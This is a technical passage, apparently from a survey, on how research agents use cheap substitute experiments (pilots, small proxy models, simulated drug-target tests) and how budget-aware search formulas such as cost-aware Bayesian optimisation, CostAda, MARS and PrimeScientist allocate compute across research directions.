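Stopping a run early is one way to replace a full experiment with a shorter, smaller or simpler one that predicts its result. A research agent can also train on a tenth of the data, use a smaller model, remove parts of a program, or test a drug target in cells instead of in a living animal.

A substitute experiment can fail because it is noisy or because it is insensitive. If it is noisy but right on average, the agent can average several runs. An insensitive experiment leaves out whatever produces the effect, so repeating it only gives a more precise estimate of no effect.

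### Which errors repetition can fix

Suppose a change improves the full experiment's result by Δ, and the cheap test shows a fraction g of that improvement. Each cheap run has random noise with standard deviation s, so the average of r runs has mean gΔ and standard deviation s/√r. The agent passes a candidate if this average exceeds a threshold that 10% of useless candidates exceed by luck. If Δ is 1.8 times s, the chance that the agent passes the change is as follows.

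| Share of the effect that appears in the cheap test | 1 run | 4 runs | 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| A tenth | 14% | 18% | 29% |
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Half, in the wrong direction | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |

To pass the change 90% of the time, the agent needs about

r = (2.56·s / gΔ)²

runs. That is two runs if the whole effect appears and about 200 if only a tenth does. If the full experiment costs 20 times as much as the cheap test, 200 repeats cost as much as ten full experiments, so a very weak signal is of little more use than none. In the last row, repetition does harm, because it makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

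The log from a single run doesn't distinguish a good idea that got an unlucky result from one whose benefit the test can't detect, because it shows "no improvement" for both.

### Five-minute pilots

The judges in the earlier section on language-model filters chose without running any experiments. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, measured how much an agent gains if it can run small pilot experiments before choosing.

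The researchers used AIRA-dojo, a tree-search agent that repeatedly modifies its best program so far. The agent worked on 20 machine learning tasks involving text or tables. It had 24 hours on one GPU for each task, and the researchers ran every task ten times. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs but fully ran only one. A language model chose that program in a knockout tournament, comparing two candidates at a time using their plans and code, along with earlier programs and their scores. In a second version, an agent could also spend about five minutes on pilot experiments, except when the step was only to fix a bug.

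A score of 0 matches the worst result of any agent on a task, and 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent picks one of 15 candidates | Score after 24 hours | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By reasoning alone | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| By reasoning after pilots | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| By running all 15 | 0.748 | – |

The last row is an upper limit, not a usable method, because only the winning candidate's run counted towards the 24 hours. Reasoning alone closed 42% of the gap between random choice and this limit, and pilots closed 70%. Pilots took time from the same 24 hours, so the version with pilots progressed more slowly at first and overtook the others later. The model's thinking time did not count towards the 24 hours. For reasoning alone, it was about 40 minutes per run, and including it would lower the score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

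The evidence that either method beats random choice is fairly modest. A randomly chosen run with reasoning alone beat a run without it 59% of the time, and the figure for pilots was also 59%. The 95% confidence intervals start at 50.7% and 50.2%, just above the 50% that would mean no difference. Since the two figures are almost equal, the evidence that pilots improve on reasoning alone is weaker than the scores suggest. The study covers only one agent design, one benchmark and one language model, Qwen3.6-27B. Still, the searches produced new best results on two of the tasks, including 94.1% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, where the previous best for an agent was 90.4%.

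### Longer pilots

To find out how long a pilot should be, Foster and colleagues ran a separate test with a different model, GPT-5. They took 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches on 40 image, video and audio tasks, leaving out near-ties. For each pair, GPT-5 had to pick the program that led to the better result, either directly or through later programs based on it.

| Time for pilots | Correct choices |
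|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 78.52% |
| 30 minutes | 82.78% |
| 4 hours | 84.02% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and GPT-5 was right 64.66% of the time in a similar test without pilots. The first five minutes of a pilot therefore helped far more than the next four hours. The researchers used five-minute pilots in the full searches because a four-hour pilot would take a sixth of the agent's total time.

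The small gain from longer pilots suggests that noise wasn't the main problem. If extra time had only averaged out noise, and both the noise and the true differences between programs followed bell curves, accuracy would have risen from 78.5% to about 90% at 30 minutes and 96% at four hours. Some of the shortfall may have other causes. The better program of a pair sometimes won because the later search happened to go well, which no pilot could predict. Agents also tended to leave time unused, so the researchers told them they had 45 minutes when they had five. But part of the remaining error probably comes from what the pilots left out.

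### Shortcuts that mislead

Most of these programs can't finish in a five-minute pilot, so the agents simplified them. They trained on part of the data, for fewer epochs or with smaller batches, and replaced ensembles (several models that vote) with a single model. The prompt had suggested some of these shortcuts. Foster and colleagues identified the shortcuts by searching the pilots' code for keywords, then compared how accurate the choices were with and without each one.

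Most changes to the training procedure were associated with more accurate choices, but removing the learning-rate schedule and simplifying data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples, such as cropped or flipped images) were associated with much less accurate ones. Pilots on the full data were also more reliable than pilots on a sample. Testing on several splits of the data didn't consistently help, because those pilots often ran out of time. The agents decided when to use each shortcut, so these comparisons don't prove that the shortcuts caused the errors. It is plausible that they did, because many of the programs owed their results to the schedule or augmentation that the pilot had removed or simplified.

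Suppose program A reaches 85% accuracy and program B reaches 83%, with augmentation contributing 5 points to A and 1 point to B. In pilots that omit augmentation, A averages 80% and B averages 82%. If the noise in each pilot has a standard deviation of 2 points, running one pilot per program picks B, the worse program, 76% of the time. Averaging nine pilots per program raises the chance of picking B to 98%.

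If the two programs differ only in their augmentation, removing it for the pilot makes them identical. An agent that always removes augmentation from its pilots therefore can't use them to discover a better form of it, however many it runs. The same is true of learning-rate schedules, and of any idea that works only with a particular schedule. The time limit could make agents miss such ideas, though the study didn't measure how many they missed. The study's design offers some protection, because the model that makes the final choice reads the complete programs as well as the pilot results, and could notice that the pilot had removed the difference between them.

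A safer pilot keeps whatever the hypothesis changes and simplifies only what the candidates share. Even this can fail when the simplified parts interact with the parts being tested. For example, a high learning rate may work only with a schedule that lowers it later.

### Small models that rank datasets wrongly

Companies that train large language models often use small ones to choose the training data. They train the same small model, called a proxy model, on each candidate dataset and recommend the one that gives the best result. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) shows that this method can rank datasets wrongly, and that repeating the runs doesn't solve the problem.

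Each dataset has its own best learning rate, and the team that trains the large model will tune the settings to the dataset it receives. Proxies should therefore compare datasets at their own best rates, but researchers usually train every proxy with identical settings, which compares the datasets at one arbitrary rate. In one example, a model with 125 million parameters did better on DCLM, a well-known collection of web text, than on a version with more of its repetitive documents removed. At a slightly higher learning rate, the order reversed. The researchers had used three random seeds for each combination of dataset and learning rate, so the reversal wasn't due to one unlucky run.

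They explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step improves the validation loss by about

ηa − ½η²b

Here, *a* measures how well the training data pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the validation data, and *b* measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces that benefit. The ranking depends on *a* at a low rate, but *b* can reverse it at a higher rate, as in this invented example.

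| Dataset | a | b | Gain at η = 0.01 | Gain at η = 0.1 | Gain at its own best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 10 | 0.0095 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.9 | 6 | 0.0087 | 0.060 | 0.068 |

The proposed fix is to train the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ for language models. The approximation explains why rankings change with the learning rate, but it doesn't show that the low-rate ranking is correct. In the example above, A ranks higher at the low rate, although B is better when each dataset has its best rate. Support for the fix comes from a proof for a much simpler kind of model and from experiments with real models.

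Wang and colleagues got encouraging results from proxies trained at low learning rates. They ranked 23 datasets with three kinds of proxy, then tuned a 774-million-parameter model separately on each dataset. The rank correlation between the proxy's order and the large model's was below 0.75 when the proxies used standard learning rates, but above 0.92 for all three kinds at rates below 10⁻⁴. With standard rates, a team that tried only the proxy's top few datasets could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available.

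Low rates also made rankings vary less from seed to seed and allowed shorter runs. After 27% of the training steps, the ranking from one low-rate proxy already had a correlation above 0.95 with the large model's final ranking.

The largest model in these experiments had about a billion parameters. Every model trained on each text only once, so the repaired test couldn't detect an advantage that appears only when a model trains on the same text several times. Wang and colleagues leave that case, and datasets that present texts in a planned order, to future work.

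A low-compute test that has proved reliable for one kind of hypothesis may still be insensitive to another. For example, training at a very low learning rate seems to be a good shortcut for comparing datasets, but it would be a bad one for comparing learning-rate schedules.

### Paying for a more sensitive experiment

*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a choice between a cheap test and an expensive one that can detect more. It simulates genetic data, protein levels, heart scans and medical records for 54,000 people. The agent has to find which few of 2,941 proteins cause heart disease, and whether a drug should raise or lower each one. The researchers know the correct answers because they built the simulation.

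An agent can analyse the data for free and buy two kinds of simulated experiment. A cell test costs $150,000 and gives a noisy measurement of a protein's immediate effect. A knockdown, which suppresses the protein in a living organism, costs $400,000 and measures the effect over five years without added noise. In 15 of the 20 simulated populations, one of the causes acts mainly over those five years, and agents are told in their instructions that the cell test won't show such effects.

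In the simulation's code, 4 to 10% of a delayed effect shows up in the cell test. If the five-year change in heart-chamber size were 1.0, the cell test result would centre on 0.04 to 0.10, with noise of 0.04 to 0.07. Averaging repeated tests could reveal a signal that small, but an agent can't buy the same test of the same protein twice. An agent limited to cell tests would at best mistake a strong cause for a very weak one.

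Nine language models worked on each population at three budgets ($0, $450,000 and $2 million), for a total of 540 episodes. A budget of $450,000 pays for one knockdown or three cell tests, and $2 million pays for five knockdowns. The scores below are out of 100, and the bottom row averages all nine models.

| Model | $0 | $450,000 | $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 41.1 | 37.6 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.7 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
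| Sonnet 5 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 31.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13.8 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.9 | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| All nine models | 13.1 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

Larger budgets did not measurably help the two best agents. Between $0 and $2 million, Opus 5 gained 0.13 points and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.07. The confidence intervals run from about −9 to +9 and from −10 to +10, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Both models found 64% of the causes with no experiments. With $2 million, Opus 5 found 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol found 60%. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B improved more, but they bought only one and four experiments in total, so experimental results can't explain their gains. Each model had only one attempt per population and budget, so luck could have strongly affected the results.

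With $2 million available, Opus 5 spent 93% of it and GPT-5.6 Sol spent 95%, so unspent money doesn't explain the result for the best agents. All nine models together spent a simulated $156 million, about 35% of what they could have spent, on 377 knockdowns and 36 cell tests. Of these 413 experiments, 171 tested a real cause.

The agents chose some experiments well. In six populations, a cause and a harmless protein depend on the same genetic variant, so the genetic data alone can't show which one is the cause. The two best agents tested the real cause in 14 of 24 episodes with these populations. But agents also wasted experiments. In 16 episodes, an agent ordered an experiment in the same turn as its final answer, so the episode ended before the result arrived. Three of the smaller models named a total of 25 proteins as causes even though a knockdown had shown no effect.

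The budget made no difference to whether the agents tested delayed effects. None of the 413 experiments tested a delayed cause or the harmless protein paired with it. Across the 405 episodes with such a pair, only one agent named the delayed cause.

The weakness of the cell test can't be the reason, because the agents bought ten times as many knockdowns, which could detect delayed effects, but never used them on the right proteins. They probably chose what to test from the free data, which came mostly from people's first visit, when a delayed cause has had little effect. If so, the free analysis was the cheap, insensitive test, and a larger budget for experiments wouldn't have helped with proteins it kept off the shortlist.

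A fifth of the participants had a second visit about five years later, so the agents had some data on later effects. But a simulation error produced the wrong kind of follow-up heart scan in 9 of the 15 affected populations, which may have made delayed causes harder to find there.

### Checking a cheap test against full experiments

Before relying on a substitute test, an agent or its user can try it on candidates whose results in the full experiment are already known. The sample must not be limited to candidates that passed the substitute test, because it will then leave out the ones the test rejects and make the test look better than it is.

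Random candidates avoid this problem but can require many full experiments. If one candidate in 20 is good, finding ten good ones takes about 200 experiments. Planting known effects takes far fewer. In machine learning, someone can remove a component known to help, such as data augmentation, and then submit it as if it were new. Margolis and colleagues suggest similarly implanting known protein effects in real medical data and checking whether an agent finds them. They take the idea from the Kepler planet survey.

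The planted improvements should cover each way a good idea might work. Some should help immediately, some late in training, and some only with the full data or a large model. The check should also include changes that do nothing, to show how often the test passes a useless candidate.

The next step is to run the substitute test several times on every candidate and calculate each group's retention rate, first from single runs and then from averages. The groups need separate rates because, as with filters, an overall rate could hide the loss of a whole group. If averaging raises a group's rate substantially, the test is noisy for that group, and the agent can decide whether the repeats would use less of the budget than a full experiment. If the rate stays close to the rate for useless changes, the test is insensitive. If it falls below the rate for useless changes, the test is misleading, and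 repeats will make the problem worse.

When the agent will use the test to rank candidates, the check should also include the two measures that Wang and colleagues used, rank correlation with the full results and top-k regret. Top-k regret is the same regret as in the study of research world models, calculated for the k candidates that the test ranks highest. As in that study, low regret doesn't guarantee a high retention rate.

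Small checks leave considerable uncertainty about the retention rate. If all ten planted improvements in a group pass, the true rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If 20 out of 20 pass, the lower limit is 86%.

If the smaller experiment is insensitive to a group of proposals, the agent can restore whatever that experiment left out, or reserve part of the budget to run full experiments on some of the group without the smaller one first. The agent also needs to recognise these proposals before it tests them. A description of the change may be enough, as it was for the models that predicted the effect of frozen embeddings from the code.

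## Dividing the remaining budget among research directions

After each experiment, a research agent has to decide how to use the rest of its budget. It can continue with the direction that has done best so far or try another. Some systems make this choice with a formula that takes the budget into account.

Such a formula may penalize each direction for the compute and tokens it uses, so that a direction that uses more has to bring more improvement to get the same share of the budget. It may also narrow the search as the budget runs out, so that late experiments go mostly to directions that have already done well. Both rules can make a search more efficient, but they can also cause budget-induced selection bias. The penalty works against hypotheses that take more compute or tokens to test, and narrowing works against those that start badly or come up late.

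### Improvement per unit of cost

Charging for cost has a long history in Bayesian optimisation, the method that BOHB uses to choose promising candidates. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model gives a range of likely scores f(x) for each untested candidate x. If y* is the best score so far, the expected improvement is

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − y*, 0)]

A result below y* counts as zero, not as a loss, so a candidate that will probably fail can still rank highly. For example, a 10% chance of improving the score by 1 gives an expected improvement of 0.10.

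Ranking candidates this way makes sense if all experiments cost the same, but they rarely do. Lee, Perrone and colleagues (2020), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization*, timed 5,000 random configurations for each of five standard machine learning models, and the times often differed by a factor of ten or more. The usual correction is to divide by the cost c(x), which gives the expected improvement per unit cost:

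EI(x) / c(x)

This is still in use. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) adopts it and describes the search as a rate-of-return problem.

Suppose one experiment has an expected improvement of 0.02 and uses 1 unit of the budget, while another has an expected improvement of 0.10 and uses 10 units. The expected improvement per unit is 0.02 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the agent picks the first. That is the right choice if there are ten such small experiments and their gains add up, because together they have an expected improvement of 0.20 for the same 10 units.

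Running the small experiments first is the wrong choice if they run out and leave too little budget for a large one. Suppose the budget is 10 units, there is only one experiment of each kind, and both gains are certain. The agent runs the small experiment, has 9 units left and can't run the large one, so it gains 0.02 instead of 0.10. If the large experiment needed 1,000 units and brought a gain of 10, an agent with a budget of 1,000 that made the same choice would get 0.2% of the possible gain.

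Xie, Astudillo and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index*, cite a proof that the rule can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy because it runs too many low-cost experiments of little value. They also point out that the rule ignores how high costs are overall, so if every experiment costs the same, the agent makes the same choices whether that cost is 0.0001 or 1,000,000.

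The bias also appeared when Lee and colleagues compared the two formulas on 20 small tuning problems. Dividing by compute did worse than ignoring it on nine of them. In one of these, the best configuration was among those that needed the most compute, and the agent spent its time on many that needed very little. Dividing by compute works well when the best configuration needs little of it, but nobody knows before the search whether that is the case.

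### Repairs to the formula

Lee and colleagues propose cost cooling, which reduces the importance of cost as the search goes on:

EI(x) / c(x)^α

The exponent α is the share of the search budget that remains, so it falls from 1 to 0. In the example above, the experiment that needs more budget overtakes the smaller one when 10^α drops below 5, after the agent has used about 30% of the budget. If the larger experiment needs more than the remaining 70%, the agent starts to favour it only when too little budget is left to run it.

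The full method, CArBO, first spends an eighth of the budget on low-cost configurations spread evenly over the search space, then applies cost cooling. On almost all of the 20 problems, it reached good configurations faster than the alternatives. On one problem, for instance, with three configurations running at a time, it reached an error of 4.8%, compared with 5.5% when the search ignored cost and 5.6% when it divided by cost. Cost cooling alone did less well, usually beating at least one of those two methods but not always both.

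*Pareto-efficient Acquisition Functions for Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (2020) proposes another repair, which rules out any candidate if another offers more improvement at a lower cost, then chooses among the rest. *Evolve Cost-aware Acquisition Functions Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that learns during the search whether to divide by cost or ignore it. Multi-step planning simulates several experiments ahead, so it would account for the fact that running the cheap experiment first puts the expensive one out of reach. Xie and colleagues object that these simulations take a lot of computation and can be numerically unstable.

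Their own repair comes from an economics problem called Pandora's box. A person faces a row of closed boxes and knows the odds of each prize. Opening a box costs money, and the person keeps only the best prize found. The solution gives each box a number g, its Gittins index, which solves

EI(x; g) = λ·c(x)

Here EI(x; g) is the expected improvement over a score of g, and λ converts cost into units of score. The index is the score at which stopping is exactly as good as opening one more box, after counting the cost of opening it. The best policy is to open the box with the highest index and stop once the best prize so far is at least as high as every remaining index.

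The smaller a limited budget is, the larger λ is. The next table shows how this changes the choice between two experiments when the starting score is 0.

| | Cheap experiment | Expensive experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 10 |
| Possible result | 50% chance of 0.04 | 10% chance of 1.00 |
| Expected improvement | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Expected improvement per unit cost | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Index with a large budget (λ = 0.001) | 0.038 | 0.90 |
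| Index with a small budget (λ = 0.01) | 0.020 | 0 |

Dividing an experiment's expected value by the resources it needs ranks the smaller experiment above the larger long shot at any budget. The index ranks the long shot higher when the budget is large and the smaller experiment higher when the budget is tight. An agent that follows the index will therefore test different hypotheses under different budgets, and it can be right to do so.

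The proof that this policy is optimal assumes that one box gives no information about another, and that spending has to stay within the budget only on average. The first assumption fails in research because one result often changes what the agent should expect from related experiments. Xie and colleagues therefore recalculate the odds after every result, so the proof no longer guarantees that the policy is optimal. In their tests, the index matched or beat the strongest alternative on most problems of medium difficulty. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the same index to decide when to end a search.

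### CostAda's credit for past gains

Bayesian optimisation needs a model that predicts each candidate's result. Systems that search by rewriting programs usually have no such model, so they credit directions that have recently produced improvements. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) introduced CostAda, which also takes into account how much of the budget each improvement used.

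CostAda keeps several separate groups of programs, called frontiers. At each step, it picks a frontier, and a language model writes a new program based on the ones there. The frontier then receives the credit

(λ·g + (1 − λ)·δ) / (1 + w·log(1 + cost))

where

- g is the improvement over the best program in any frontier
- δ is the improvement over the best program in this frontier
- λ is the share of the budget already spent
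- w is the cost weight, which equals λ but never falls below 0.25
- cost is the price of the step, in multiples of a typical model call

Suppose two steps each improve the best score by 0.03, but one uses as much of the budget as a typical call and the other uses six times as much. They would receive equal credit if the improvement were not divided by the budget used.

| Cost weight w | Credit at cost 1 | Credit at cost 6 | Ratio |
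|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (first quarter of the budget) | 0.026 | 0.020 | 79% |
| 0.5 (half the budget spent) | 0.022 | 0.015 | 68% |
| 1 (budget nearly gone) | 0.018 | 0.010 | 57% |

CostAda uses a logarithm, so it penalizes expensive steps much less than dividing by cost would. If one step costs six times as much as another and brings the same improvement, dividing by cost would give it only 17% of the other's credit. Under CostAda, halfway through the budget, the expensive step needs only about 1.5 times the improvement to earn the same credit.

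CostAda penalizes cost more heavily as money runs out, while cost cooling penalizes it less. Lee and colleagues use cost cooling to run cheap experiments first and learn where expensive ones are worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues justify CostAda's schedule by arguing that an expensive step late in the search may leave too little money to build on what it finds. Neither paper compares the two schedules, but which is better probably depends on whether a direction needs follow-up work. A direction that a single experiment can settle can wait until the end, but one that needs ten more steps has to start early.

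CostAda also narrows its search in two ways as its budget runs down. Each frontier's chance of being chosen next depends on how much it has recently improved the overall best score, adjusted for cost, plus a bonus for frontiers the system has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to the share of the budget that remains, so it shrinks to zero. Within a frontier, the chance of deliberately building on an unusual program also falls. In one logged run, that chance was 46% with 92% of the budget left, 26% with 32% left, and 15% at the end.

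When choosing the next frontier, CostAda credits each one only for improvements that beat the overall best. In the same run, one step improved its own frontier by about 7% but didn't beat the overall best, so that frontier got no credit for it. A direction that improves steadily from a poor start therefore depends on the shrinking bonus to be chosen until it beats the overall best.

A third mechanism counters this narrowing. When progress stalls and enough money is left, CostAda makes an extra model call to suggest three new tactics. The largest gain in the logged run came from tactics suggested this way.

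### A proof that assumes equal gains

Zhang and colleagues also prove that ignoring cost can be very inefficient. Suppose there are K frontiers, and every step on any of them improves the best score by the same amount. One frontier costs c per step and the others cost κ times as much. A system that ignores cost sees identical gains everywhere, so it can't tell which frontier is cheap. Their Proposition 1 states that for any such system, the cheap frontier can be placed so that the system expects to achieve at most

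1/K + 1/κ

of the best possible result, apart from a rounding factor that approaches 1 as the budget grows. With ten frontiers and a cost ratio of ten, that is at most 20%. With two frontiers and a cost ratio of six, it is at most 67%. A system that tries each frontier once and then follows the highest gain per unit cost gets close to 100% if the budget is large enough.

The result depends on equal gains across directions, which Zhang and colleagues assumed to isolate the effect of budget use. Under that assumption, a direction that uses more of the budget never yields more in return, so avoiding it loses nothing. In research, such a direction may be worth pursuing because it leads to something the others can't reach. If it brought no gain on the first step and a very large one on the third, a system that tried each frontier once would drop it after the first. The proposition shows that a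 system can waste most of its budget by ignoring how much each direction uses, but it doesn't show that penalizing directions for using more is safe.

### CostAda's results

Zhang and colleagues tested CostAda on eight problems. Seven were mathematical, such as packing 26 circles into a square, and one was to write a program that filters noisy signals. They used two language models, GLM-5 with a budget of $1 per search and GPT-5.4 with $5, and ran each search three times. They compared CostAda with AdaEvolve and EvoX, which adapt their search to progress but not to the remaining budget.

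CostAda had the best average score in all 16 combinations of problem and model. In 13 of them, it needed at most half the budget to match the final score of the better of the two comparison systems. Some margins were tiny, and three runs are too few to settle any single comparison. But a system no better than the other two would be very unlikely to come first all 16 times.

To find out how much the budget rules contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time on three of the problems. Higher scores are better.

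| Problem and model | Full CostAda | No charge for cost | No adjustment to the remaining budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal filter, GLM-5 | 0.722 | 0.685 | 0.647 |
| Signal filter, GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.706 | 0.709 |
| Points in a triangle, GLM-5 | 0.0313 | 0.0228 | 0.0251 |
| Points in a triangle, GPT-5.4 | 0.0326 | 0.0274 | 0.0291 |
| Circles in a square, GPT-5.4 | 2.621 | 2.605 | 2.594 |

Both rules raised the best score in every row. Planning for the right budget also seems to help. In 14 of 16 comparisons, searches given a $0.50 budget from the start did at least as well as searches given a $1 budget had done after spending $0.50.

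Penalizing token use suits these problems because the evaluator scores each program directly and many small improvements are available. The differences in token use also came from the length of prompts and answers, since the budget doesn't count the time programs take to run. The main experiments had only two frontiers, so they provide little evidence of how CostAda would treat one direction that uses many tokens among many that use few.

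### MARS and the reward for speed

Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, charge for running time instead. MARS is a tree-search agent for machine learning, released in February 2026. It gives each working program the reward

R = G·(t/L)^w

where t is the program's running time, L is the time limit and w is −0.07. G is the program's score on a scale from 0 for the worst program so far to 1 for the best. The search then favours branches with high average rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that a 0.1% gain in accuracy is often useless in practice if it raises the training time from one hour to ten.

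The penalty is small at the default setting. The table shows the score a faster program needs to match the reward of the best program so far.

| Speed compared with the best program | Score needed, w = −0.07 | Score needed, w = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times as fast | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10 times as fast | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 60 times as fast | 0.75 | 0.54 |

With w = −0.15, a one-minute program needs to score only about halfway up the scale to match a best program that takes an hour.

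Chen and colleagues compared these settings on 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a collection of 75 past data-science competitions, with 24 hours on one GPU for each task. The default setting did best. Removing the compute penalty made the results worse, and so did the stronger penalty, which made the search favour trivial, fast programs over better ones. This is direct evidence that too strong a penalty pulls a research agent towards ideas that need little compute.

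The benefit of the mild penalty is less certain. With it, 19.5% of the programs MARS tried improved on the best so far, compared with 16.1% without it. The standard errors are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the difference is about 1.7 times its own standard error and could be due to chance.

With the same language model and time limit, MARS won a medal in 43.1% of attempts, compared with 24.4% for AIRA-dojo, the tree-search agent from the study of five-minute pilots. But MARS also has a memory for lessons from earlier programs and splits its code into separate modules, so the reward formula can explain only part of that gap.

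MARS is also designed to start with ideas that need little compute. Its first proposal has to use the most lightweight model on a list of candidates, and the prompt rules out heavy data augmentation and ensembles. Later proposals may use moderately more compute. MARS considers entirely new designs again whenever several programs in a row have failed to improve the best score, so it can move on to heavier methods if time allows.

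### PrimeScientist and the narrowing search

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from September 2026 that adjusts how widely it searches to the number of tokens it has left. One language model, the reflector, writes research plans and revises them after each result, and a coding agent carries them out. Both draw on the same budget of 1.5 million tokens. The plans form a tree in which each revision branches from its parent.

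To choose a plan, PrimeScientist starts at the root of the tree and picks one branch at a time at random, with probabilities proportional to

Q^α, with α = min(1/r, 10)

Q is the branch's value, the average score of the plans tested in it, and r is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose two branches have values of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Budget left | α | Chance of picking the 0.6 branch | Chance of picking the 0.4 branch |
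|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 25% | 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 10 | 98% | 2% |

Narrowing the search like this makes sense because the earlier an experiment runs, the more choices it can inform. The last experiment can't inform any, so it should go to whichever direction looks best.

Over a whole search, the effect on the weaker branch is moderate. If the agent makes ten choices, with r falling from 1 to 0.1 in equal steps and the values staying the same, it picks the weaker branch 2.8 times on average, compared with 4 times when α is fixed at 1. But the weaker branch's share falls sharply during the search, from an average of 1.2 of the first three choices to 0.3 of the last three. A direction that comes up late therefore has much less chance of being tested than an equally promising one available from the start.

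The total budget also affects the choice directly. An agent that has used 750,000 of 1 million tokens picks the weaker branch 16% of the time. With a budget of 3 million tokens and the same results so far, it would pick that branch 37% of the time. The coding agent receives no instructions about the remaining budget, so this effect comes from the formula, not from a model reacting to a number in its prompt.

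An untested plan has no score, so PrimeScientist values it at Q·√P, where Q is now the parent's value and P is the reflector's estimate of the plan's promise, from 0 to 1. If the parent's value is 0.6 and the reflector's estimate is 0.25, the plan is valued at 0.3. Against a tested alternative worth 0.6, its chance of being chosen is 33% at the start, 6% with a quarter of the budget left, and 0.1% with a tenth left. If the reflector underrates a class of ideas, as some of the judges in the earlier section on filters did, even a modest bias nearly excludes those ideas as the budget runs out.

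### Ideas that get worse before they get better

PrimeScientist also prunes its tree by excluding a new plan from further selection if the plan scores more than 0.05 below its parent's current value. This saves money on revisions that have clearly failed, but it can also discard good ideas that lower the score at first. For example, if the parent's value is 0.60 and a new model design scores 0.54 with an unsuitable learning rate, the agent drops the design, even if tuning would have raised its score to 0.75.

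The rule can also remove plans that scored low only by chance. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the parent's value is accurate, about one in six plans that are exactly as good as their parent will fall below the limit.

A research direction can survive many failed variants, although each variant gets only one chance. When all the revisions of a plan have been excluded, the reflector can write more, and one of them might return to the same idea. The scores of pruned plans also don't count towards the value of the branch they came from. Suppose a plan that scored 0.60 has four revisions, one that scored 0.70 and three that scored 0.40 and were pruned. The branch has a value of 0.65, the average of the two remaining scores, whereas the average of all five is 0.50.

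### How well the narrowing works

Yu and colleagues tested the selection formula by replacing it with alternatives and keeping everything else the same. *Random* picks each branch with equal probability, *greedy* picks the branch with the highest value, and *UCT* is a standard rule that adds a bonus for branches the agent has rarely tried. On eight tasks with GPT-5, the average scores were as follows.

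| Selection rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| PrimeScientist | 0.598 |
| Greedy | 0.563 |
| UCT | 0.551 |
| Random | 0.546 |

Random selection beat PrimeScientist on two of the eight tasks. It scored 0.750 against 0.698 at finding rewordings of questions that make language models give false answers, and 0.516 against 0.512 at speeding up a program that blurs images. Each figure comes from only one search per task.

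A second comparison used the smaller GPT-5-mini on six tasks and kept α constant in the alternatives. PrimeScientist ran three searches per task, and each alternative ran two.

| Exponent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Rises as the budget shrinks (PrimeScientist) | 0.537 |
| Always 10 | 0.507 |
| Always 0 (random selection) | 0.502 |
| Always 3 | 0.452 |

Going by the reported spread between searches, PrimeScientist's lead over random selection is only slightly more than one standard error. Its lead over a constant exponent of 3 is much larger relative to the spread. But this middle setting oddly did worse than both extremes, which suggests that luck strongly influenced the averages.

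Random selection also beat PrimeScientist, 0.664 to 0.555, on QuestBench, which tests whether a language model can choose the right question to ask when a problem lacks information. With GPT-5, PrimeScientist scored higher, 0.682 to 0.545. There were too few searches to tell whether some tasks favour a wide search or the differences were due to chance.

Yu and colleagues also compared the whole PrimeScientist system with a version of Karpathy's autoresearch loop that had the same token budget. On 12 questions from FIRE-Bench, where agents try to rediscover published findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and the simple loop 0.702. Much of that gap comes from one question, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. On eight programming tasks, PrimeScientist averaged 0.482 and the loop 0.443, but the entire gap comes from one task, and on the other seven they averaged 0.505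 and 0.506.

PrimeScientist reached these scores with fewer attempts, 13 instead of 27 per question on FIRE-Bench. This is useful when experiments are expensive, but it is partly because planning leaves fewer tokens for experiments. In an analysis of the programming tasks, planning used 38% of the tokens.

Planning also makes PrimeScientist less suitable for small budgets, because each round of writing new plans takes 100,000 to 300,000 tokens. One round could use up a budget of 250,000. On a task to speed up a database, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 with that budget and the simple loop scored 0.52. With 1 million tokens, PrimeScientist was ahead, 0.57 to 0.54. On two other tasks, it had no consistent advantage at any of the four budgets.

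### Best scores and the range of hypotheses

The experiments on CostAda, MARS and PrimeScientist measure the best score a search reaches and, in some cases, how quickly it gets there. None measures the range of hypotheses the search covered. A system could therefore succeed by these measures while testing only one productive direction.

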